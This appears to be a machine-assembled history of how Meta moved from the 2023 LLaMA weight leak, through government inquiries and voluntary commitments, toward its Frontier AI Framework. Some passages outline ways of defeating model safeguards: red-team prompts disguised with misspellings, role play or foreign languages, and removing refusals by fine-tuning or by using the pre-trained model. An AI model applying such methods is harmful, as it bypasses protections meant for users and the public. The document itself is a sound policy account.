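# How Meta came to publish its Frontier AI Framework, 2023 to 2025

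## The leak of the LLaMA weights in March 2023

Meta meant its language model LLaMA only for approved researchers, but the model's weights leaked in March 2023. On 3 February 2025, the company published its Frontier AI Framework, a set of rules for finding severe risks in its AI models and for deciding when to withhold a model or stop developing it.

### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is, in practice, a set of files containing billions of numbers called weights, or usually "parameters" when people count them. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next word of a text well, and nearly everything the model can do afterwards depends on them. Anyone with the files and a suitable computer can run the model, or fine-tune it by training it further for their own purpose, without the developer knowing.

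A developer that wants other people to use its model has to decide whether to give them the weights. OpenAI kept the weights of the model behind ChatGPT. Users type into a web page and the model runs on OpenAI's machines, so the company can refuse a request, close an account, fix a weakness or switch the model off. A developer that publishes open weights, for anyone to download, gives up all of those controls. Gated release is a middle option in which only applicants the developer has approved get the weights. The developer can choose the recipients and bind them with a licence, but each recipient then has a copy, and one careless recipient is enough for the weights to leak.

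Nobody can recall weights that have spread, because they are ordinary files. A copy works as well as the original, and deleting one leaves the rest intact. The developer can't force a correction on people who hold old copies either. In a letter to Meta that June, the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) wrote that a company can adapt a centralized model when it sees abuse, whereas an open one, "once released to the public, will always be available to bad actors".

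### What Meta announced in February

Meta announced LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI) on 24 February 2023. The accompanying paper, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), describes four models with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta trained these fairly small models on much more text than usual, using 1 trillion tokens (pieces of words) for the two smaller ones and 1.4 trillion for the two larger. Training a model of a given size this way costs more, but the finished model is cheap to run. The 13-billion-parameter model fitted on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

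It also scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks, with less than a tenth of the parameters. Touvron and colleagues compared the 65-billion-parameter model with two of the strongest models then described in print, DeepMind's Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) and Google's PaLM (540 billion). It beat PaLM on all but two of the common-sense reasoning tests for which both had scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, it scored 63.4%, against 67.5% for Chinchilla, 69.3% for PaLM and 43.9% for GPT-3. Touvron and colleagues suspected that it trailed Chinchilla and PaLM because they had trained it on too few books and academic papers, 177 gigabytes in all, while the competing models had used up to two terabytes of books. A brief round of fine-tuning raised the score to 68.9%, still well below the 77.4% that an OpenAI model had reached. That gain gives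 some idea of how much an outsider with the weights might improve the model.

In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said it was sharing the model because few researchers could afford to train or run large language models, which held back work on known faults such as bias, toxic output and misinformation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on Instagram that the company was "committed to this open model of research", as Fortune (2023) reported. But to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", Meta chose a non-commercial research licence for the weights and promised to decide case by case on applicants from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. On the page for *LLaMA* on GitHub, a code-sharing site, it asked applicants to fill in a Google form. It emailed a personal download link to those it approved. Some industry researchers complained that Meta had turned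 them down for no apparent reason, according to 80 Level, a trade site.

Touvron and colleagues tested the models for toxic text, stereotypes, gender bias and false answers, and conceded that these tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks". None of these tests measured how much the models would help someone commit fraud or write malware. In June, two US senators accused Meta of having made no meaningful assessment of the risk before release.

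### The first days of March

Meta's access restrictions kept the LLaMA weights from the public for about a week. According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, a torrent of LLaMA appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on Friday 3 March. Torrents let people who are downloading a file pass pieces of it to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* says a user called "llamanon" posted it in a thread about role-playing chatbots on Thursday evening, Indian time. The two dates conflict, and the time difference widens the gap because India is ahead of America.

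Someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA, beside the company's application form. They did this through a pull request, an edit that anyone can submit and the page's owner can accept or ignore, titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". The 4chan link spread quickly, and several torrents were circulating by the following week, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

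The best account of what happened over the weekend comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher known on GitHub as shawwn (2023), who published the full text of his interview with The Verge. It is one participant's account, and he is plainly proud of his part in it. Presser started downloading the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, so Presser wrote and publicized a short script, llama-dl, that used it to download all four models, about 235 gigabytes, from Meta's own servers in under 20 minutes.

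According to Presser, Meta shut off the link within two hours. In an early version of his *llama-dl* web page, Presser (username shawwn) noted the closure at 2:43 a.m. US Central time, probably on Sunday 5 March. At 3:58 he added that he had copied everything to Cloudflare, a hosting company, and pointed the script there. Meta's countermeasure therefore lasted 75 minutes, though he later remembered it as 90. The new source was several times slower than Meta's servers but still faster than the torrent.

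This was possible partly because Cloudflare had a hosting service that did not charge for data sent out. Hosting companies usually charge for every gigabyte they send, and a popular file of this size would normally cost the person sharing it thousands of dollars. Presser's announcement drew more than 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the weights, though he gave no count.

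The files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked copy with the one Meta distributed and that they matched. Meta would not answer the outlet's questions about the leak's source. Presser guessed from the personal link that the leaker was an approved applicant and not an employee, and he thought Meta could identify the person by checking the link against its list.

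Some people doubted that the leak was an accident. The pull request with the torrent link stayed up on Meta's page for days, though Meta could have closed it in seconds, and a commenter under Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* asked whether this was a leak or a publicity stunt. The open pull request made that a fair question, but Meta also cut off the fastest download in the middle of a weekend night and started sending takedown notices, which a company that wanted the weights to spread would hardly have done.

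### Takedown notices and a statement

Meta began sending takedown notices within days of the leak. Clement Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, passed on the text of one, and Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quoted it on 7 March. In it, Meta asked for the removal of a user's copy of LLaMA, calling it an "unauthorized distribution" of its property. The copy was offline by the time Vice published.

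A larger notice followed on 20 March. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), the contractor OpSec Online asked GitHub to remove Presser's llama-dl and said that all or most of its forks (copies made by other users under their own accounts) infringed Meta's rights to the same extent. GitHub accepted this claim and applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

llama-dl was a short script and a page of instructions. The weights were on Cloudflare and on the computers of everyone who had joined the torrent, and the notice mentioned neither. The Hugging Face user Neko-Institute-of-Science offered a converted copy of the weights in *LLaMA-7B-HF*, along with a torrent of all the sizes labelled 4 April, two weeks after GitHub had acted. Presser had written on the first weekend, "The torrent isn't going anywhere," and he was right. The notices made LLaMA somewhat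 harder to find on two well-known sites. In them, Meta complained only that people were distributing its property without permission, and did not claim that the model was dangerous.

Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak to reporters. Its spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and said "we believe the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness". That strategy was to give the weights only to approved people, but anyone could get them that week. Later in March a spokesperson told Vice that LLaMA was for research purposes only and that the company investigated suspected violations of the licence. Meta did not announce new rules for deciding what to release in either statement, and it gave no sign at the time that the leak would lead to a safety framework. Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens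 debate*, reported that the company would not give up its open research practices.

### How people took it

Chris Meserole, who directed an AI initiative at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, thought Meta had tried for a sensible middle and ended up "in the worst place of all". He told CyberScoop that the public still had little access to the model, but that it was "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". The argument is that a licence only stops people who respect licences. It has some merit, although the downloaders whom reporters found that month were hobbyists and engineers who ignored the licence without meaning harm.

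Jack Clark, a co-founder of Meta's competitor Anthropic, was less concerned with LLaMA itself than with the trend it was part of. He wrote in his newsletter on 6 March that nobody really knew what such models could do, so each widely distributed one was another chance for somebody to find "a genuinely dangerous feature". He saw a "race to the bottom" from maximal control of models to maximal diffusion, and he thought the incentives behind it were strong because openness set Meta apart from companies that kept their models closed. The cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish had a more immediate worry and told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". He added, "Open sourcing these models was a terrible idea." Meta had not quite open-sourced LLaMA, but the leak had made its weights widely available.

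Others welcomed the leak. Di Ferrante said that open systems were a net good because they kept OpenAI and a few others from becoming the only companies able to offer complex models. Presser argued that using a language model for evil takes talent, dedication and time, which bad actors tend to lack, though he granted that automated phone scams against old people were easy to picture. Stella Biderman took neither side. She ran EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab that had published open models of its own. She thought the leak would damage trust between companies and the academics they share research with, and would "make it harder for people to release things". She also doubted that many people had the hardware to use the largest model.

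### What people built, and what went wrong

People quickly found ways to run LLaMA on less powerful hardware. Analytics India Magazine reported that over the first weekend, people ran it on a single consumer graphics card by storing its weights less precisely, and someone ran the smallest model on an ordinary desktop processor. On 5 March, shawwn copied onto the llama-dl page a comment from a user who had the 65-billion-parameter model working on one GPU rented for $1.50 an hour. On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running LLaMA on machines without a powerful GPU. By 5 April, the developer Justine (2023) had described a change that cut llama.cpp's loading time.

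New models came almost as fast. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. Others made a chatbot called Vicuna, and on 19 April Willison (2023) wrote about LLaVA, which combined Vicuna with a vision model so that it could process images. It is hard to say how much of this depended on the leak, because a Stanford laboratory was the kind of applicant Meta had in mind, and Justine told new llama.cpp users to request the weights from Meta.

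The clearest case of misuse that month was a chatbot described in Vice's *People Used Facebook’s Leaked AI to Create a ‘Based’ Chatbot*. Alfredo Ortega, a security software engineer, connected LLaMA to the chat service Discord under the name BasedGPT, on a server with more than 350 members. Users got it to rank ethnic groups from worst to best and to defend a racial slur, though most of the people who read this ugly output had gone looking for it. The chatbot also could not tell Vice's reporter who had won the Second World War.

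Three months after the leak, the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law cited only two further examples of LLaMA's use in its letter. People had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had taken down its public demonstration of Alpaca, which gave false and troubling answers. The senators wrote that it was "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting the model. In March, The Verge had quoted the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who said there did not seem to be any documented cases of the long-predicted malicious use, for any language model. They defined malicious use narrowly, excluding cheating students and websites full of AI-written spam. Misuse of LLaMA was also hard to document, because a person who runs it at home leaves no record with Meta, and a phishing email written with it looks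 much like any other.

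## The senators' letter of June 2023 and Meta's answers to governments that year

On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had judged the risk of releasing LLaMA. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its ranking Republican. In May they had questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who agreed with calls for a new AI regulator, according to VentureBeat. The senators asked Zuckerberg to answer by 15 June but did not mention a subpoena or any penalty for missing the date.

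### The letter and its nine questions

In their letter from the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, Blumenthal and Hawley acknowledged that open models have benefits. They wrote that researchers with a full model can test it and build on it together in ways that closed systems such as GPT-4 do not readily allow, and that a larger community can find and fix weaknesses. They also worried that competition would suffer if AI expertise were concentrated in a few big companies. Hawley seems to have been sincere about this concern. At a July hearing, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he described a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI as "the true nightmare".

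The senators objected to how Meta had handled this particular release. They wrote that Meta appeared to have "failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment", although it "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They put "leak" in quotation marks and pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success, but they did not accuse Meta of wanting the weights to spread.

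The senators illustrated the risk by comparing LLaMA with ChatGPT. They wrote that when asked to "write a note pretending to be someone's son asking for money", ChatGPT refuses on ethical grounds, while LLaMA produces the note. They said LLaMA would also give answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. The comparison is a little unfair technically, because ChatGPT was a finished product that OpenAI had trained to refuse such requests and LLaMA was a raw model, but it more fairly describes what the public had received. The senators also acknowledged that criminals had already used ChatGPT for malware, phishing and fraud, so its refusals were far from reliable.

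Several of the nine questions were about the time before release. The senators asked how Meta had assessed the likelihood and consequences of LLaMA reaching people it had not approved. They wanted to know how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, whom it had consulted, and which safeguards it had used and which others it had considered. They also asked what Meta had done during and after training to stop the model from helping with fraud, self-harm and cybercrime.

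The senators asked how Meta was tracking LLaMA's distribution and misuse, including fraud and spam aimed at users of its own platforms, and requested copies of any takedown notices. They also asked whether the episode had changed Meta's policies on sharing models, whether Meta had trained LLaMA on anything from Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp users, and when it used personal data for AI research generally.

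The senators' remaining questions were about future releases. They asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use a model through an API (a connection to a model running on the company's own machines) or in a restricted environment, and when it thought giving them the full model was necessary. They also asked how Meta weighed risks before releasing a sophisticated model, and whether it would publish that reasoning, as OpenAI had done in its "system card" for GPT-4.

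In Question 6, the most far-reaching, the senators asked whether Meta had developed policies or guidelines for when it believed AI models should not be available to the public. They gave two examples: limiting access when a model is highly capable at particular tasks, or limiting it according to the number of parameters. Parameter count would have been a poor guide, as LLaMA's results against the much larger GPT-3 had shown. A rule based on capability is harder to write, because somebody has to decide which tasks matter and how to measure performance on them. Meta did not publish capability-based rules until February 2025.

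### What Meta had tested

The senators based their charge on the LLaMA paper and on the model card, a short document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses and limits. They wrote that Meta had given few details of its testing "aside from technical measurements of bias", which somewhat understates what the paper contains. Touvron and colleagues ran four sets of tests and reported some unflattering results that a company wanting only to advertise its model would have left out.

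Meta's researchers tested toxicity by having LLaMA complete about 100,000 prompts and using an automatic service to score each completion from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The largest model averaged 0.128, which rose to 0.141 when they added an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased. To test for stereotypes, they gave the model pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, and recorded which it rated as more probable. LLaMA rated the stereotyped sentence as more probable 66.6% of the time on average, about the same as GPT-3 at 67.2%. For pairs about religion, LLaMA's figure was 79%.

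In the gender test, the model had to work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about people's jobs. With male pronouns, the largest model was right 72.1% of the time, but only 63.3% when the job was mostly held by women. On questions designed to draw out false beliefs, it gave truthful answers 57% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-3.

These measurements cover what LLaMA says to its users, but not who those users might be or how they got the model. Meta AI's *LLaMA Model Card* also omits these questions. In it, Meta listed researchers as the intended users, warned that the model could produce offensive or false text because it had not been trained on human feedback, and advised against building applications on it without further work on the risks. The section on ethical considerations mostly covered the data and the model's likely outputs, and nowhere in the card did Meta discuss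 what would follow if people outside the approved group got the weights.

The senators were right about wide dissemination, but their criticism of Meta's risk assessment was too sweeping. In the two documents it published, Meta had assessed the risk that LLaMA would be biased, rude or wrong, but not the risk the senators cared most about, that someone outside the company would use the model to cheat people. Meta may have assessed that risk privately, and it could have said so in answer to the senators' first question.

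### Replies to the senators

Open-source developers and their allies objected to the letter. VentureBeat collected several reactions, the most careful from Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab. He accepted that people could use LLaMA for disinformation or spam, but did not consider its release "an unacceptable risk". He argued that the models were smaller and less capable than the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and not dramatically bigger than what volunteers had already released. A government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had since published a better model of 40 billion parameters, so withholding LLaMA would have made little difference. He thought it was often better to regulate the uses of a technology than its availability.

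Manning's defence depends on how LLaMA compared with other models in 2023, so it doesn't cover a future open model that is the most capable in the world. Someone who accepts it still needs to know at what point the risk would become unacceptable, which is roughly what the senators asked in question 6. Manning wanted government and researchers to develop norms for everyone who builds or uses large models.

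Vipul Ved Prakash rejected the worries themselves. He was co-founder of Together, a company running a project to recreate LLaMA's training data for open models, so he had an interest in the outcome, but he had also helped build a widely used anti-spam system. He said spammers would not bother with language models because they had much cheaper ways to write messages. He compared LLaMA to programming languages, which nobody restricts even though some people use them to write malicious programs. His point about cost is strong for bulk spam but weaker for the senators' example of a plea from somebody's supposed son, where the criminal needs to convince one particular victim and might pay more for a convincing message.

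Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the letter a "nasty gram" and an example of the "politics of intimidation." He argued that the senators had not proposed a rule but had implied an "or else." He expected lawmakers to pressure the companies that host open models next, and so to regulate open source without passing a law. Thierer's description of the pressure is fair, though asking a company how it assesses its products is also an ordinary part of a senator's job. The pressure had little visible effect on Meta that summer.

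### Zuckerberg's staff meeting and Llama 2

No written reply from Meta to the senators is publicly known, though the company may have sent one privately. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat. On 8 June, two days after the letter, he told a company-wide meeting that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach" to AI research and would build generative AI into "every single one of our products", VentureBeat reported. He showed employees the chatbots planned for Messenger and WhatsApp, and an internal tool, running on LLaMA, for trying out such chatbots. Barinka (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg tries to reassure employees that Facebook's parent has an A.I. strategy*, placed the meeting two weeks after the last of 10,000 job cuts. He was trying to persuade an anxious workforce, and the speech was probably not a reply to Congress.

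The following week VentureBeat cited a report from The Information, a technology news site, that Meta wanted to make the next LLaMA available for commercial use. On 18 July, Meta (2023) released Llama 2 free for research and business, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. "I believe it would unlock more progress if the ecosystem were more open," Zuckerberg wrote on Facebook, as Fortune (2023) reported. People still had to request the download and accept a licence, but Meta no longer restricted the weights to researchers. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) says that the first LLaMA had drawn more than 100,000 requests, but the senators had asked how many people Meta approved.

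Meta took more visible care over safety this time. It had employees, contractors and outside firms "red-team" Llama 2, attacking it with hostile prompts to see what it could be made to do. Meta (2023) described this work in October, in a document for the British government. The testers tried to get hateful content, help with crimes such as human trafficking, and medical or financial advice the model was unqualified to give. They disguised their requests with misspellings, false premises, role play and languages other than English. Meta also tested whether Llama 2 could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and reported that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". It did not explain there what would have counted as more than marginal, or what it would have done about it. In the same document, it cited a public event in Las Vegas in August, after Llama 2's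 release, at which more than 2,500 hackers attacked models from several companies.

Llama 2 came with an acceptable use policy and a Responsible Use Guide. The policy, part of the licence, banned using the model for crime, harassment, fraud or deception. Engadget's *Meta and Microsoft release Llama 2, an AI language model for commercial use* also listed spam among the banned uses. Meta set up an email address for reporting violations. The guide gave developers building products on the model advice on choosing a use, preparing data, fine-tuning, and filtering inputs and outputs.

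These measures partly answer the senators' question about training a model to resist abuse, and Meta's documentation was much fuller than for the first LLaMA. But the use policy has the same weakness as the old research licence, which stopped nobody in March. The safety training could also be avoided, because Meta published the pre-trained model alongside the version tuned for conversation. A person who disliked the refusals could start from the pre-trained model, which lacked them. According to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said at the July hearing that anyone can take a published model and tune it very cheaply, for instance to behave as a troll.

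Meta released Llama 2 six weeks after the letter, but there is no good evidence that the letter caused the extra safety work. Meta's October document described that work at length without mentioning the senators or the leak. Llama 2 was also a commercial product aimed at businesses, so it needed to behave better than a research model whether or not the senators had written.

### The White House commitments

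The week Meta released Llama 2, it and six other companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders for reporting flaws, mark AI-generated images and sound, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

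The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which the White House named as examples. They therefore did not cover Llama 2. The promise to protect weights covered only "proprietary and unreleased" ones, so companies could still publish any weights they chose. The companies also agreed to look for dangers such as help with biological weapons, but none of the eight commitments required them to withhold a model in which they found such a danger.

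At the hearing on 25 July, Blumenthal called the commitments "profoundly significant", but then "unspecific and unenforceable". He also asked the witnesses about open models, a week after Meta had released its new one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, said that the growth of open models was heading down "a very dangerous path" because developers lose all control of a model once they release it. Bengio wanted careful evaluation before each release, under a definition the government would keep updating. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested that people who release open models might have to accept liability for misuse.

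Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the companies had done. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company one point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Meta scored 20 out of 30, or 66.7%. The 16 companies that had signed by then averaged 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%.

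| Commitment | Meta's score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 100% |
| Information sharing | 75% |
| Research on societal risks | 75% |
| Public reporting | 71% |
| Red-teaming | 67% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 67% |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 50% |
| Security of model weights | 0% |

Meta earned its red-teaming points for testing both inside and outside the company, and lost one because its tests did not cover every danger on the White House list. It scored zero for weight security, as did most of the other companies. The zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of Meta's practices, not that they found bad ones. They also scored each company on its flagship model, and a company that gives away the weights of its best-known models has less to report about protecting them.

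The one open disagreement was over the commitment to share information. Meta claimed to have met it by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting and did not credit it again as information sharing, which they took to mean telling governments or other companies something not already public.

### Britain asks for safety policies

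In September 2023, ahead of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan asked leading companies for their safety policies. Six of them, including Meta, published their answers on 27 October. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* announced that the government had published its own list of good practices the same day.

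The first item was "responsible capability scaling". A company following it would set out in advance which risks it would watch for, whom it would tell if it found them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow down or pause. This went beyond the senators' question 6, which was only about releasing models, because companies would also consider when to stop building them.

Under that heading Meta wrote about its decade of research, its five "pillars" of responsible AI and the White House commitments, which it called "an important first step". It named no risk threshold and did not say that it was preparing any. The White House commitments contained no thresholds either. Meta repeated its sentences about those commitments almost word for word under three other headings. Under the heading about monitoring misuse after release, its whole answer was "See response above."

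Meta came closest to answering question 6 in the part about reporting flaws. It wrote, "Not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences," and then praised openness for the cases where it is appropriate. Meta thereby admitted that some models should stay closed, but it did not say which ones or how it would decide.

Within days, 15 researchers had graded the companies' answers. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues gave each company 2 points for each of the government's 42 practices it met, 1 for each it might have met and 0 for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked every score. Anthropic scored highest with 82%, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI were all close to 75%. Amazon got 58% and Meta 48%, the lowest score and the only F.

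Meta lost most of its points on securing weights and on preventing and monitoring misuse. A company that releases its models openly loses points in these areas almost automatically, because once it has published the weights it can do little about misuse beyond trying to enforce its licence. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues quoted the government's own paper on this point and acknowledged that they were entering an "emotive debate". One of them, Jeffrey Ladish, had already taken a side in that debate after the leak in March.

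Meta lacked a policy on capability scaling. A defender of the company could reasonably say that the marking scheme assumed closed models, but a company can decide when to stop scaling whether or not it publishes weights. Of the six companies, only Anthropic had published such a policy, although DeepMind and OpenAI said theirs were on the way.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an indefinite halt to work towards smarter-than-human AI, found all six answers inadequate. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Nate Soares and Matthew Gray ranked the top answers differently, but both put Meta's last. Gray summarized Meta's answer as "Believes in open source; fighting the brief at several points."

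## What Meta promised in Seoul in May 2024

At the end of 2023, Meta, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, had no published rule for when it would hold back a model or stop building one. In May 2024 it promised the British and South Korean governments that it would write one.

### Where safety frameworks came from

Such a set of rules is generally called a safety framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* traces the first examples to late that year, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework.

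The Forum, an industry body for AI safety, calls the structure "if-then". A company names a dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it, and takes stated precautions if a model has it. A later version of Anthropic's policy, for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. People who disagree about whether such a model will exist can still agree on what to do if it does. The company also decides before it has an expensive finished model it wants to release.

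METR had only three frontier AI safety policies to study when it first compared them in August 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists nine elements. Companies set capability thresholds, decide when and how often to test, and try to test thoroughly enough not to underestimate the model's capabilities. They describe how they will protect the weights from theft and limit misuse of the deployed model. They also state when they would halt deployment, when they would halt development, who oversees all this, and how they will update the policy.

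The part about theft is less relevant to Meta than to Anthropic or OpenAI. Those two companies keep the weights of their main models private, so theft is one of the few ways they could lose control of a dangerous model. Meta publishes its weights, so its control over a dangerous model depends almost entirely on its decision whether to release the model.

### Zuckerberg's interview in April

On 18 April 2024, the day Meta released the first Llama 3 models, Zuckerberg told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he was strongly inclined towards open source but had not committed to releasing everything (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Mark Zuckerberg*). He said that if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and Meta felt it was irresponsible to open the model, "then we won't".

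Patel asked what kind of change he had in mind. Zuckerberg found this hard to answer in the abstract and said the question was which behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate. He took social media as his example, where Meta had sorted harmful behaviour into 18 or 19 categories and built systems to detect them. Patel objected that anyone with the weights can remove safeguards by fine-tuning. "That's true," Zuckerberg said, and he expected people in bad faith to "try to strip out all the bad stuff". This was a large concession, because his test for closing a model was whether Meta could mitigate the harm, and he had agreed that a common form of mitigation fails against the people most likely to cause it.

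Zuckerberg mainly replied that concentrated AI could be as dangerous as widespread AI. He said that someone who went back two years with today's knowledge of security holes could hack almost any system, and that an untrustworthy government or company with much stronger AI than everyone else would have a similar advantage. He argued that if good AI is open, defenders can all upgrade together. This is plausible for software, which people can patch. When Patel asked whether biological weapons work the same way, Zuckerberg said he wasn't sure that everything did. He suggested that developers could leave certain knowledge out of a model's training.

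Near the end of the interview, Patel said he wished Meta had a written framework, as other labs did, naming concrete findings that would rule out open release. Zuckerberg called this "a fair point on the existential risk side", but said Meta concentrated on harms that people were already causing, such as violence and fraud. He guessed that these would remain the main problem for another generation or two of models. Less than five weeks later Meta promised to publish a framework, though there is no sign that the interview influenced that decision.

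### The commitments of 21 May

Britain and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May, six months after the summit at Bletchley Park. On the first day they announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names nine American companies: Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

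Meta had joined the Frontier Model Forum the day before, together with Amazon. To join, it had to show that it was developing or deploying frontier models and had a record of building in safety measures. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, had said after the LLaMA leak that Meta ended up "in the worst place of all", but he now said he was "thrilled" to welcome the company.

The signatories' main promise was to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next AI summit, in France, which governments later scheduled for February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The companies also affirmed eight existing good practices, which match the eight White House commitments of 2023 almost one for one.

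The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for missing the deadline. Some companies missed it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list that covers the original signatories and four later ones, still showed six companies without a framework well after the French summit.

The companies made eight numbered commitments about what they would do and what their frameworks would contain. In commitment I, they promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would consider foreseeable misuse and how well their safeguards work.

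In Commitment II, the companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to check whether a model had crossed one, and to monitor how close it was. They also promised to explain how they chose the thresholds and to give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. They were to take advice on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate.

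A footnote lets companies choose whether to define a threshold by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. But it adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Zuckerberg's "qualitative change" would not meet this condition, because nobody could say whether it had happened. The footnote doesn't specify who should be able to make the assessment, so a threshold that only the company can check might still qualify.

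In Commitment III, the companies promised to explain which safeguards would keep risks within the thresholds. Under Commitment IV, if a model's risks exceeded the thresholds, they would go on developing and deploying it only if the risk left after safeguards would be below them. "In the extreme", if no safeguards could achieve that, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

This was new for Meta, whose White House commitments had contained no such duty. The weakness is that each company chooses the threshold, tests the model and judges the safeguards itself, so a company that badly wants to release a model can judge itself leniently at every step.

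In commitments V and VI, the companies promise to keep improving their methods and to assign named roles and enough resources to the work. In commitment VII, they promise to tell the public how they are carrying out the rest. They may leave out information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", though they should still share more detail privately with their governments, as appropriate. In commitment VIII, they promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess their risks, their frameworks and whether they follow those frameworks. The words "if at all" mean that a company could comply by reporting that it involves no outsiders.

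Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, but said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments. A spokesperson answered that the agreements "speak for themselves", according to the publication's article *AI Seoul Summit*.

### Why a company that publishes weights could sign

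Meta could accept all eight commitments and continue publishing weights. The text does not ban open release or require an outside body to verify anything. It mentions protecting weights twice, both times referring only to unreleased weights. Meta's duty to guard a model's weights therefore ends if it assesses the model, finds the risk tolerable and publishes them.

Another signatory, the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute, also had open models, including one that Christopher Manning had cited in defence of LLaMA. It said in the British press release that it was "committed to open source its large language models". In the same release, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, promoted Llama 3 and the safety tools released with it. He called "democratizing access" essential and did not mention thresholds or the promise to stop.

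The commitments also apply only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The first LLaMA probably would not have qualified, because its best version trailed Google's and OpenAI's models on important tests. A company that publishes models somewhat behind the leaders could argue that the commitments don't apply to those models.

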